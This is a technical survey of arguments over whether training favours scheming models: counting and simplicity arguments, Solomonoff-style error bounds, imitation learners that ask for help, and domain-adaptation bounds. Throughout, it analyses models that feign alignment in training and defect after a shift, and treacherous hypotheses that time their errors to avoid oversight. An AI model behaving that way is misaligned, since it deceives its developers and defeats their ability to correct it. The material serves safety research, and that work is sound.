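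Belrose and Pope argue that there is very little reason to worry about scheming without the *principle of indifference*, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give all of them equal probability. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, any event gets 50% if the options are that it happens or that it doesn't. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

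If the parallel holds, the number of possible schemers or other proxies is no reason to expect one. But that alone isn't a reason to expect the intended objective. Training led the addition network to add rather than memorize, but its test problems came from the same source as its training problems. In the coin game, an agent that seeks coins and one that goes right have both learned a general rule, and both do well on new levels from the training source. A bias against memorizing therefore isn't enough to determine which rule the agent learns.

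Belrose and Pope answer that the search for a model's true goal is misguided. They compare it to a puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at small black dots, which in its surroundings are usually flies, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not determine whether the frog is aiming at flies or at black dots. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner goal to determine. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. This reply is reasonable where most of the dots are flies. Where most of them are pellets, though, the two descriptions predict different behaviour, which is the concern after a distribution shift.

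#### Measuring the bad networks

Later experiments tested whether networks that generalize badly are also more complex. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider the region of parameter settings around a trained network that behave almost identically to it. They estimate the chance that a random draw from the network's initialization distribution would land in that region. This chance is a prior weight, so a chance of $2^{-L}$ corresponds to a description length of $L$ bits.

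In an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, the poisoned network ended up with a smaller region than the normal one, and so a longer description. Its region was larger for much of training, apparently because the poisoning slowed its learning. It became smaller than the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, about when the poisoned network's loss on ordinary held-out images diverged strongly from its loss on the images it was being trained to get wrong. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding mislabelled images equal to only about 3% of the training set made the region noticeably smaller.

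These estimates are more useful as comparisons than as absolute lengths. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose put the chance at 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, more than the roughly 1 billion needed to write out the parameters at 32 bits each. They say it is unclear how close the estimates are to the true values.

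The poisoned networks also resemble only one kind of wrong model, a copy of the correct model with an added exception. The exception naturally takes more bits. An agent that learns to go right instead of seeking the coin is not a coin-seeker plus an exception, so the same reasoning doesn't show that it takes more bits.

### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger objected that they had counted the wrong things. Training chooses parameters, and many parameter settings compute the same function, so a sound count has to include every parameter setting, or every program, that implements each function.

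*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* shows how strongly giving every program equal weight favors simple rules. Suppose every program is 2,000 bits long. A rule that needs all 2,000 bits has only one program. A rule that needs 1,000 bits has about $2^{1000}$ programs, because the other 1,000 bits can be filled with any dead code, which the computer never runs. (The exact number is somewhat smaller because a few bits have to mark where the working part ends.) The shorter rule therefore gets about $2^{1000}$ times the weight, so counting programs is nearly equivalent to preferring short descriptions.

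Counting programs explains why the addition network generalizes. A program that memorizes has to store 992 sums at about 14.3 bits each, or about 14,200 bits in all. A program that adds digit by digit needs far fewer bits. That leaves more bits free, so the program has vastly more versions. The count over programs therefore predicts that networks will generalize, and the failure of the count over functions is not evidence against that prediction.

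The same calculation answers a second parody in the essay, because a memorizing network's description has to cover the whole program, including the stored sums. Belrose and Pope suggest that simplicity arguments would also predict memorization, since a memorizing network could be very simple outside its training data, for instance by giving the same answer to everything.

One commenter on the essay illustrated the equivalence with strings. "The goal is", followed by whatever is in memory, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", just as the list of all possible goals is longer than a list with one entry. This works if a model has a place in memory that holds its goal and anything stored there would lead it to behave well in training. Hubinger acknowledged that the formalism helps avoid mistakes in reasoning but doesn't prove that deception is likely. Proving that would require showing that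 schemers have more parameter settings than models with the intended objective, and nobody has counted either.

Carlsmith also replied to the essay, arguing that the fact that networks don't memorize is evidence against schemers only if someone can name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate for the property training favours, but schemers may have it too.

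### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

The worried version of the argument is that if almost any long-term goal would lead a schemer to behave well in training, then training can select a very simple one. A model that earns its reward by wanting what the developers specified must have that particular goal. In Hubinger's analysis, which Carlsmith examines, all the models have the same world knowledge and planning ability, and differ only in the length of their goals.

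Carlsmith finds that people who make this argument often leave "simple" undefined, and separates three meanings:

- *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program someone would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It depends on the language.
- *Parameter simplicity* is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm.
- *Trivial simplicity* just means higher prior probability. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to have committed a murder, then "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

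Trivial simplicity can't support a prediction, because using it means assuming the probabilities that the argument is supposed to establish. Belrose and Pope object to description length for the same reason. If a code is efficient in the sense that it gives likely hypotheses short names, then calling a hypothesis simple only means that it is likely.

Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity because there is a plausible reason for training to favour it. A goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for other work that earns reward. Another reason sometimes given for training to favour simplicity is that simple theories of the world tend to be true, though Carlsmith points out that this applies less readily to goals. Favouring simple theories of physics will improve a model's predictions, but there are no true goals for a simple goal to match.

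#### Two estimates

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a complicated concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts like this and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model's total.

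Even this overstates the argument's strength, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it convincingly. Both the honest model and the schemer therefore need the concept, and the schemer can be simpler only in what it takes to turn a concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of the imperfect and impermanent. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it isn't clear that someone who already understands both needs more machinery to pursue one than the other.

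Hubinger describes this step as a "pointer" from the goal to a concept elsewhere in the model. Suppose the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at 15 and *wabi-sabi* at 125,355. The first number takes about 4 bits and the second about 17. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts (about a million billion), 50 bits are enough to number them all. At one parameter per bit, even a goal whose pointer took no bits would save only about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

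Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the differences "may be quite small" and other considerations could outweigh them. A schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may itself take parameters. Concepts that come up often in training may be easier to turn into goals, which would favour the specified goal. And if training searched hard for the simplest possible goal, it should produce models with a goal such as maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction.

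Belrose and Pope go further and argue that the biases of real networks count against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer in training. This is a fair point about schemers, but it doesn't count against an agent that has learned to go right, since that agent behaves the same way everywhere.

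### The price of a goal in bits

Both versions depend on a quantity that neither has measured. If a model's description really does divide into parts, then

$$L(\text{model}) \approx L(\text{knowledge}) + L(\text{planning}) + L(\text{goal}\mid\text{knowledge}),$$

where the last term is the number of bits it takes to specify the goal once the model already has the relevant concepts. The hopeful version needs the intended goal to have the smallest total, and the worried version needs some proxy to have a smaller one.

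Which of these is right could depend on what the model knew before training shaped its goal. An agent that starts CoinRun from random parameters has no concept of a coin, so a description of the intended objective must include both the concept and a pointer to it, while a description of going right doesn't need the concept. A language model trained on a large share of human writing has concepts of honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful. Its intended objective then needs only a pointer to existing concepts, as do competing objectives such as getting the developers' approval. Results from CoinRun may therefore be a poor guide to language models, and vice versa.

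The changes that training made to Zhu and colleagues' programming student can be described in 3,426 bits. Those bits cover any change to the student's objective, along with its improved skill and formatting.

Whether a 50-bit difference is small depends on how training responds to simplicity. If training favours short goals only because they free up parameters, then 50 parameters in a trillion are negligible, as Carlsmith says. If the probability of learning a goal of length $L$ bits is proportional to $2^{-L}$, then a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about a million billion times as likely to be learned.

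The number of competing goals matters under those weights too. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of $2^{50}$ concepts takes a 50-bit pointer, that the developers want one particular concept, and that one concept in a thousand would make the model scheme if it became the goal. Then no schemer's goal is simpler than the intended one, but together the schemers have about a trillion times its weight. This is the corrected form of the counting argument. If the extra reasoning that scheming requires took 40 bits to describe, about five characters of uncompressed text, that would cancel the advantage. Because such a small difference can flip the argument's conclusion, the argument isn't a good basis for confidence in either direction.

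A model's description also might not divide in this way. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce a separate goal that could be swapped for another, because keeping a planner general enough to serve any goal is inefficient. They add that even an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. For example, a hospital system might use a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Belrose and Pope argue that, given enough proposals, this system would pick plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They argue that it wouldn't favour plans such as hacking its own server to change the classifier's scores or blackmailing the hospital's administration into cancelling all surgery, even though it contains an objective.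 Describing what the system pursues requires describing the proposals and the classifier together, so there may be no short, separate description of its goal.

A compression bound can't settle any of this, because a 50-bit difference hardly changes it. In the mathematics example, 50 more bits would raise the penalty by about 0.03 percentage points. Comparing the measured lengths of whole models wouldn't work either, because the measurement error is too large. For a model with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues' code takes roughly 100 million bits, and they estimate its length to within 1%, which is about a million bits, or 20,000 times the 50-bit difference.

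## The case that simplicity limits total errors under any shift

A 50-bit difference in description length could decide which objective training produces. A learner could instead keep every candidate model, weight each one by its simplicity and how well it has predicted so far, and continue learning while in use. The same difference would then add at most about 50 bits to its total loss, over any number of examples from any source. This is the third position, and it rests on a theorem older than deep learning.

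### A mixture over programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed the learner, called *Solomonoff induction*, in 1964. It starts with every computer program that could predict the data and gives each program $p$ a weight of $2^{-L(p)}$, where $L(p)$ is the program's length in bits. For each new input $x_n$, every program assigns a probability to each possible label, and the learner predicts with the weighted average. When the actual label $y_n$ arrives, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that label. This is Bayes' rule, so the learner is a Bayesian mixture, and it never settles on a single program. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first limit on its errors in 1978.

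The proof takes a few lines. Multiply together the probabilities that the mixture gave to the actual labels, one after another. Because of Bayes' rule, this product equals the weighted sum of the programs' own products (or exceeds it, if the starting weights add up to less than 1):

$$\xi(y_1,\dots,y_N) = \sum_p 2^{-L(p)} \prod_{n=1}^N p(y_n \mid x_n).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for any one program $p^*$. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

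$$\text{total loss of the mixture} \;\le\; L(p^*) + \text{total loss of } p^*,$$

with both losses in bits. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls the underlying property dominance and stresses that it requires no i.i.d. assumption.

The code-length bound needed Hoeffding's inequality, which holds only for independent examples. This proof uses only the fact that a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. It involves no probabilities over inputs, so the inputs could come from a new source every day, or from an opponent who watches the predictions and picks the hardest next input. There is also no failure probability $\delta$, because the inequality holds for each individual sequence. The bound holds for any program $p^*$, including programs that didn't generate the labels, though it is useful only if some short program predicts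 well.

Suppose that a 5,000-bit program always gives the right label with certainty. The mixture then loses at most 5,000 bits in total, and it loses at least one bit whenever it gives the right label a probability of one half or less. So it can do that at most 5,000 times, however many examples it sees. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 errors per bit. No other learner could do much better on all rules of this length. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so a learner that has to find one rule among $2^{5000}$ will have to guess thousands of times for most of those rules.

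No computer can run the full mixture, so Bushnaq restricts it to programs of limited length that run within a fixed time and memory. The same proof works as long as $p^*$ is one of these programs. Bushnaq calls such a program an efficient predictor if it predicts well, and admits to not knowing why so many real problems have one. The choice of programming language also matters a little, because switching languages adds the length of a translator to the bound and makes programs somewhat slower.

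### The version for neural networks

A neural network's parameters are real numbers, so a single setting of them has no weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the usual remedy for continuous models, which is to use the weight of a small region around the setting. Bushnaq does this for networks.

The learner starts with equal weight on every point of a large box in parameter space and updates by Bayes' rule. Choose any reference setting $\theta^*$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $V_\varepsilon(\theta^*)$ be the share of the box in which the log-probabilities of every label, on every possible input, lie within $\varepsilon$ bits of the reference network's. Then, over any $N$ examples,

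$$\text{total loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{total loss of } \theta^* + N\varepsilon + \log_2\frac{1}{V_\varepsilon(\theta^*)}.$$

To prove it, we ignore every setting outside the region, which can only lower the mixture's probability for the labels. Each setting inside the region loses at most $\varepsilon$ bits more per example than the reference. The last term is the number of bits needed to locate the region, and it takes the place of the earlier description length.

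A looser tolerance adds more bits per example but fewer for the size of the matching region. Suppose the matching region is $2^{-5000}$ of the box at a tolerance of 0.01 bits, and $2^{-8000}$ at 0.001. Over a million examples, the looser tolerance adds 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 bits to the bound, and the tighter one adds 1,000 + 8,000 = 9,000. Over only 100,000 examples, the looser one is better, with 6,000 bits against 8,100. The bound holds for every tolerance at once, so we can use whichever gives the smallest bound.

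#### Why the match must hold on all inputs

A similar quantity appears in singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning in networks that assumes i.i.d. data. The region there contains the settings that predict well *on average* over the training source, which is enough because future inputs come from the same source. Its size determines a number called the learning coefficient. Without the i.i.d. assumption, two networks that agree on average could still disagree on the inputs that come next. The coin-seeker's twin, which runs past any coin that isn't at the right-hand end, is in the coin-seeker's average-input region but not in its all-inputs region.

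The stricter condition makes the region smaller and the last term of the bound larger. How much larger is an open question, and Bushnaq suggests measuring it with the sampling methods already used for the learning coefficient. The condition can be relaxed if we know something about future inputs. For example, if an image classifier will never receive pictures above a certain brightness, the networks in the region don't have to agree on those pictures. This is still a much weaker assumption than i.i.d., since it requires knowing only which inputs are possible, not how often each will occur.

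#### Two conjectures

Program lengths are easier to reason about than the sizes of regions, so it would be useful if we could infer the size of a region from the length of a program. One of Bushnaq's two conjectures about this is that a mixture over programs can match a mixture over networks, with an added penalty equal to the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus a small penalty for rounding. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a program can simulate a network.

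The converse is that a mixture over networks can match a mixture over programs, with a penalty for describing a general-purpose computer in the network's parameters. This is probably false in general, because the definition of a network here is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, which may be unable to imitate a computer at all. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can imitate a computer. But when Bushnaq tried to prove it by storing a program's bits in a transformer's neurons, the neurons that a short program leaves unused caused a problem. Bushnaq could switch them off with strongly negative biases and then vary their other weights fairly freely, but not completely. Every restriction on the weights shrinks the region of parameters that implements the program, so the program's length enters the bound multiplied by a factor above 1. With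 a factor of 1.5, for example, a 1,000-bit program would count as 1,500 bits.

### A proxy with a thousand times the weight

The bound applies to objectives if we take the "label" to be the behaviour that the intended objective calls for. Suppose only two predictors have any weight left, one for the intended objective and one for a proxy, and the proxy's description is ten bits shorter. The proxy then starts with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the intended predictor. The two give the same probabilities to every label throughout training, so each update multiplies both weights by the same number, and the odds are still 1,024 to 1 after a million examples.

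After a shift, they disagree. Suppose that the intended predictor gives each new label a probability of 0.9 and the proxy gives it 0.1. Each label then moves the odds ninefold:

| Label after the shift | Odds for the proxy beforehand | Mixture's probability for the label | Extra loss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.101 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 114 | 0.107 | 3.07 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 0.159 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.433 | 1.06 |
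| 5 | 0.16 | 0.792 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.886 | 0.02 |

The last column compares the mixture with the intended predictor. Four labels reverse the odds, and the mixture assigns more probability to the wrong answer four times. The extra loss totals almost exactly 10 bits. It could never exceed $\log_2 1025$, which is just over 10, because the intended predictor's weight after training was 1 in 1,025.

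If the intended predictor's 90% confidence is accurate, one label in ten will favour the proxy on average. The odds then move by about 2.5 bits per label on average instead of 3.2, and reversing the odds still takes only about four labels.

Even a large disadvantage in simplicity disappears quickly. A proxy that is 50 bits shorter than the intended objective starts with about a million billion times as much weight, but under the mixture, 16 labels reverse those odds. So it matters less here whether the hopeful or the worried version of the simplicity argument is right. The intended objective doesn't have to be the simplest one, as long as its description is acceptably short.

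### When the errors come, and what they cost

All ten bits in the example are lost after the shift. The bound limits the total loss but sets no separate limit for any particular step. With i.i.d. data, Hutter also bounds the expected error on the next example, and this bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples seen, so little error remains after a long, successful training run. When the source can change, a learner may get a million examples right and then make four errors in a row.

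Training reduces the remaining total. The most the mixture can still lose relative to the intended predictor is $\log_2(1/w)$, where $w$ is the intended predictor's current weight. If that predictor takes 5,000 bits to describe, the limit is 5,000 bits before training, and training lowers it to 10 bits by eliminating nearly all the rivals. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a more general result, in which the remaining errors depend on how many bits it takes to describe the true rule to someone who already has the data.

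The odds change only when the learner receives labels. If nobody corrects it on levels with the coin in the middle, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 and the errors continue indefinitely. This seriously limits the argument in the cases that worry people most, such as questions whose answers the developers can't check. In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, the label would be wrong once the wind gauge had jammed, and updating on it would favour the system that aims for approval.

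A deployed network is also usually one frozen setting of the parameters. If training drew that setting at random from the mixture in the example, it would draw the proxy 1,024 times out of 1,025, and the proxy loses about 3.2 bits more than the intended predictor on every distinguishing example. Over a thousand such examples, the extra loss is about 3,170 bits, compared with the mixture's 10. It is also unclear whether gradient descent draws from the mixture. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a published discussion between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry objects that training can only reach solutions connected to its starting point by a path of improvements, so it may never find the solution with the most weight.

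A learner that keeps learning can still make many errors if it follows only the single best hypothesis at each moment. Suppose that the true hypothesis has a weight of 1 in 1,000 and that each of its 999 rivals makes its only error at a different time. The learner might discard the rivals one by one and make up to 999 errors, whereas the mixture would lose at most about 10 bits.

The harm an error does may have little to do with its loss in bits. Hutter extends the bound to any loss that runs from 0 to 1 per decision. If the intended predictor loses nothing, a learner that makes its decisions using the mixture loses at most $2\ln(1/w)$ in total, which is about 14 in the example and again 1.4 per bit. The bound therefore allows a loss equal to 14 of the worst possible outcomes. That is a small loss for learning the right objective if the worst outcome is a spoiled photograph, but the guarantee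 offers little reassurance if it is a crashed aeroplane.

Acting also raises a problem that pure prediction doesn't, because a driving system's errors change what it sees next. If an error puts the car in a ditch that a good driver would have avoided, the bound still holds, but it only limits the system's errors in predicting what a good driver would do from there.

### Asking for help before acting

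Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, try to prevent harmful errors rather than limit total errors. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a human worker, and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step. They assume the environment never restarts, and point out that earlier theory assumed it does, which would mean, for example, that a driving system gets a new car after every crash.

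The imitator keeps a weighted list of models of the demonstrator and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. A model stays in this group if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it takes the *lowest* probability that any leading model gives to the demonstrator choosing it.
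3. It takes each action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

When the leading models agree, the imitator acts without asking for help. If the leading models are instead the proxy and the intended predictor from the example, they may disagree about which of two actions to take. Say one model gives the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each action's lowest probability is 0.1, so the imitator takes each action 10% of the time and asks for help the other 80%. The proxy's thousandfold advantage does not change these probabilities, provided that $\alpha$ is small enough to keep the intended predictor among the leading models.

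If the true model of the demonstrator is in the group, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. The true model stays in the group forever with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. With $w$ at 1 in 1,025 and $\alpha$ at one in a million, this bound is about 99.9%. But with this $\alpha$, the proxy stays in the group until the demonstrator has given ten answers that favour the intended predictor, whereas the mixture needed only four labels to reverse the odds.

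Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rarer. If $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $A$ is the number of possible actions, then on average

$$\sum_{t} q_t^3 \;\le\; \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so $q_t$ must approach zero. But with two actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{22}$, which is too large to be a practical limit. Their main theorem, which limits how likely an event becomes when the imitator replaces the demonstrator, has the same weakness. At these settings, it is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below $1/N$, where $N$ has more than ten million digits. They call the dependence on $w$ disappointing and suspect that better bounds exist. They also suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator takes every action, so that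 the true model's weight is already fairly high when the imitator takes over.

The method did far better in a small simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature to appear with a particular probability, and leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match it. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the agent and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it requested help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the requests for a recommendation, and no client ever left. However, the true model was among the candidates from the start, and the others all had the same simple form and were not deceptive.

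Cohen, Hutter and colleagues later applied this kind of caution to reinforcement learning in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025). They propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### The dispute over learned goals

Cohen announced the imitation result in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. *Inner alignment* usually means getting a trained model to pursue the objective that its training rewards. The concern here is a treacherous hypothesis, which predicts the demonstrator correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some goal of its own.

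Hubinger replied that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away" by making the learner a perfect Bayesian, when the whole difficulty is that nobody can guarantee what a trained network will be. Rohin Shah answered that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, not the trained model. On Shah's account, the hypotheses it selects among may have goals of their own, and the algorithm, with some probability, prevents a bad one from taking control. Hubinger accepted this and withdrew the objection, but still thought most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent isn't Bayesian. Vanessa Kosoy argued that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it there is real progress. Cohen claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

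Paul Christiano objected that, even in the ideal case, the learner would have to ask too many questions. Suppose it has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about what a person would do, one of which is right, and faces 1,000 decisions. On 999 of the decisions, a single hypothesis disagrees with all the others and is wrong. On the remaining one, the hypothesis that disagrees is right, and all the others predict the same catastrophic action. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so to be safe it has to ask about all of them. A mixture that follows the majority would make only one error and lose about 10 bits, well within Solomonoff's bound, but that error would be catastrophic.

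The effect of a simpler rival depends on how much safety we want. The mixture's total loss rises by the logarithm of the rivals' advantage in weight, but if a learner must never make the catastrophic error, its requests for help can grow in proportion to the advantage itself. A 50-bit advantage therefore adds 50 bits of loss in the first case and, at worst, leads to about a million billion requests for help in the second. Christiano thought that an intended model might well need 100 more bits than an effective treacherous one, out of perhaps a trillion, and noted that this would make the method unworkable.

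Kosoy sketched an algorithm for the case where people always act the same way in the same situation. If the true hypothesis has a weight of at least $\delta$ and all the treacherous ones together have at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm makes roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$ requests. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for that case, but thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more.

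Cohen expected the ratio to be much smaller, because a treacherous hypothesis has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the truth should be shorter. Christiano answered that a part isn't always shorter than the whole. A short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so a treacherous hypothesis might be a compact way to produce a detailed model of a person. Cohen also doubted that treacherous hypotheses would spread out their errors as in Christiano's example, since this wears down the people who answer the learner's questions and helps only the other hypotheses. Christiano thought that competent ones would in any case choose to err when the learner was unlikely to ask. Neither had measured the ratio, which is essentially the same unknown quantity that left the simplicity argument undecided. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially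 Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) later argued against six reasons for thinking that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including the argument from deceptive models.

The method also requires the true model of the demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The learner must also be able to find the leading hypotheses, but gradient descent returns only one network. Developers could train several networks from different random starting points and have them ask for help when they disagree, but Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated errors, and Cohen agreed that they might. If every network had learned to go right, they would all agree on a level with the coin in the middle, and none would ask for help.

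## Carrying an error bound to a new distribution

The cumulative bounds help only if correct labels keep arriving after the shift. Developers would often prefer a certificate that they can compute on the training source $P$ and rely on for a new source $Q$ before anyone has checked answers from $Q$. This requires a limit on $\Delta_{P\to Q}$ in Zhao's equation. Several theorems provide one, but each assumes something about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.

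### Density ratios

The simplest assumption is that no situation becomes much more common. Suppose that the right response to each input stays the same, and that no input is more than $w$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. If $\ell(x)$ is the model's average loss on input $x$, which can't be negative, then

$$R_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x) \;\le\; w\,R_P.$$

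The fraction $Q(x)/P(x)$ is called the *density ratio*. If a model's certified error is 1% and no input becomes more than three times as common, its error in use is at most 3%.

Situations that are rare in training but common in use make this limit useless. Suppose one kind of situation makes up 0.1% of the training source. A model could handle it wrongly every time and still meet a 1% error bound, because these mistakes add only 0.1 percentage points to its error. If the same situation makes up half of what the model meets in use, the model will be wrong at least 50% of the time. The density ratio is 500, so the limit on error is 500%, which is vacuous.

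The next table shows what a certified error of 1% allows when some kind of situation grows to half of deployment and nothing else about the inputs changes:

| Frequency in training | Density ratio | Limit of $w$ times 1% | Largest possible error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 500% | 50.5% |
| 0 | infinite | none | 50.5% |

If a situation is rarer than the certified error rate, the model could fail on it every time without violating the certificate. The penalty for Zhu and colleagues' mathematics student was 10.9 percentage points. Even if that student had solved every training problem, its certificate would set no limit on its errors in a branch of mathematics that made up less than 10.9% of the source.

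Offsetting a density ratio of 500 with more data means making the penalty 500 times smaller. In the basic compression bound, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so this takes 250,000 times as many examples. McAllester's version for models with no training mistakes requires only about 500 times as many.

If a situation never occurs in training but does occur in use, the density ratio is infinite and the bound is void. This applies to situations that distinguish between consistent objectives, although developers usually can't know that the frequency of such situations is exactly zero, only that none turned up in training. If none of 50,000 random training levels distinguishes "reach the coin" from "go right", then with 95% confidence such levels make up less than 0.006% of the source distribution. If they make up half of the levels in use, the density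 ratio is at least 8,300, and the transferred bound is vacuous unless the certified error is below about 0.012%.

### A theorem for two sources

Research on *domain adaptation* studies models that learn from one source and then have to work on another. Usually the learner has labelled examples from the first and only unlabelled inputs from the second. The best-known theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It doesn't require a finite density ratio. For yes-or-no labels and any model $h$ in a class $H$,

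$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \tfrac12\, d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

- $R_P(h)$ is the model's true error on the training source, which a compression bound can limit.
- $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$ is a divergence. For each pair of models in $H$, we compare how often they disagree under $P$ and under $Q$, and take the largest difference. Labels play no part in it, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it.
- $\lambda$ is the joint error, the smallest value of $R_P + R_Q$ that any single model in $H$ achieves.

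To prove the theorem, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ is wrong under $Q$, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree, so $R_Q(h)$ is at most $R_Q(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement under $Q$. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under $P$ by at most $\tfrac12 d$. Under $P$, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

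#### Why the joint error stays unknown

Reducing the coin game to one choice between left and right shows what happens to consistent objectives. The coin is always on the right in training and always on the left in use.

Suppose $H$ contains only the rule "go right". This rule makes no errors in training, and the divergence is zero because $H$ contains no other rule that could give different outputs. The bound is then $\lambda$, which is 0 if the developers wanted the agent to go right and 1 if they wanted it to fetch the coin. The training labels and the unlabelled new levels are identical in the two cases, so nobody can tell from them which value is correct, however many there are.

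Adding the coin-seeking rule to $H$ makes $\lambda$ 0 for either objective, since $H$ then contains a perfect rule for each. But the two rules never disagree in training and always disagree in use, so the divergence term is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

No other choice of $H$ avoids the problem. On each new level, whatever a model does is wrong under exactly one of the two objectives, so its error rates under them add up to 1. The theorem holds under both objectives. If the model made no errors in training, adding the two inequalities gives

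$$1 \;\le\; d(P,Q) + \lambda_{\text{coin}} + \lambda_{\text{right}}.$$

Therefore, the last two terms of the theorem add up to at least one half under at least one of the objectives. If the measured divergence is small, the joint error must be large for one objective, and developers can tell whether it is the intended one only with labels from the new source. If they had such labels, they could test the model on them, and its description length would no longer matter, as in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues for a different source.

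#### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that a cleverer learner can't, in general, make do with weaker assumptions. They consider three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that the joint error is small, and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same (covariate shift). Covariate shift with either of the other two isn't enough. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the inputs gives the learner at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new inputs.

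One of their constructions uses numbered points along a line. The training source produces only odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the new source produces only even-numbered points. $H$ contains rules that answer 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Because the odd and even points alternate, any two such rules disagree about equally often on both sources, so the divergence is close to zero. If the even points are also labeled 0, the joint error is zero. If they are labeled 1, the joint error is almost 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs in both sources.

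A popular remedy is to re-weight the training examples so that they resemble the new inputs. The same paper describes two tasks that look alike to the learner but have opposite labels in the new distribution. Re-weighting brings the error close to 0 on one task, where ordinary training gets almost everything wrong, but fails almost completely on the other, where ordinary training does well.

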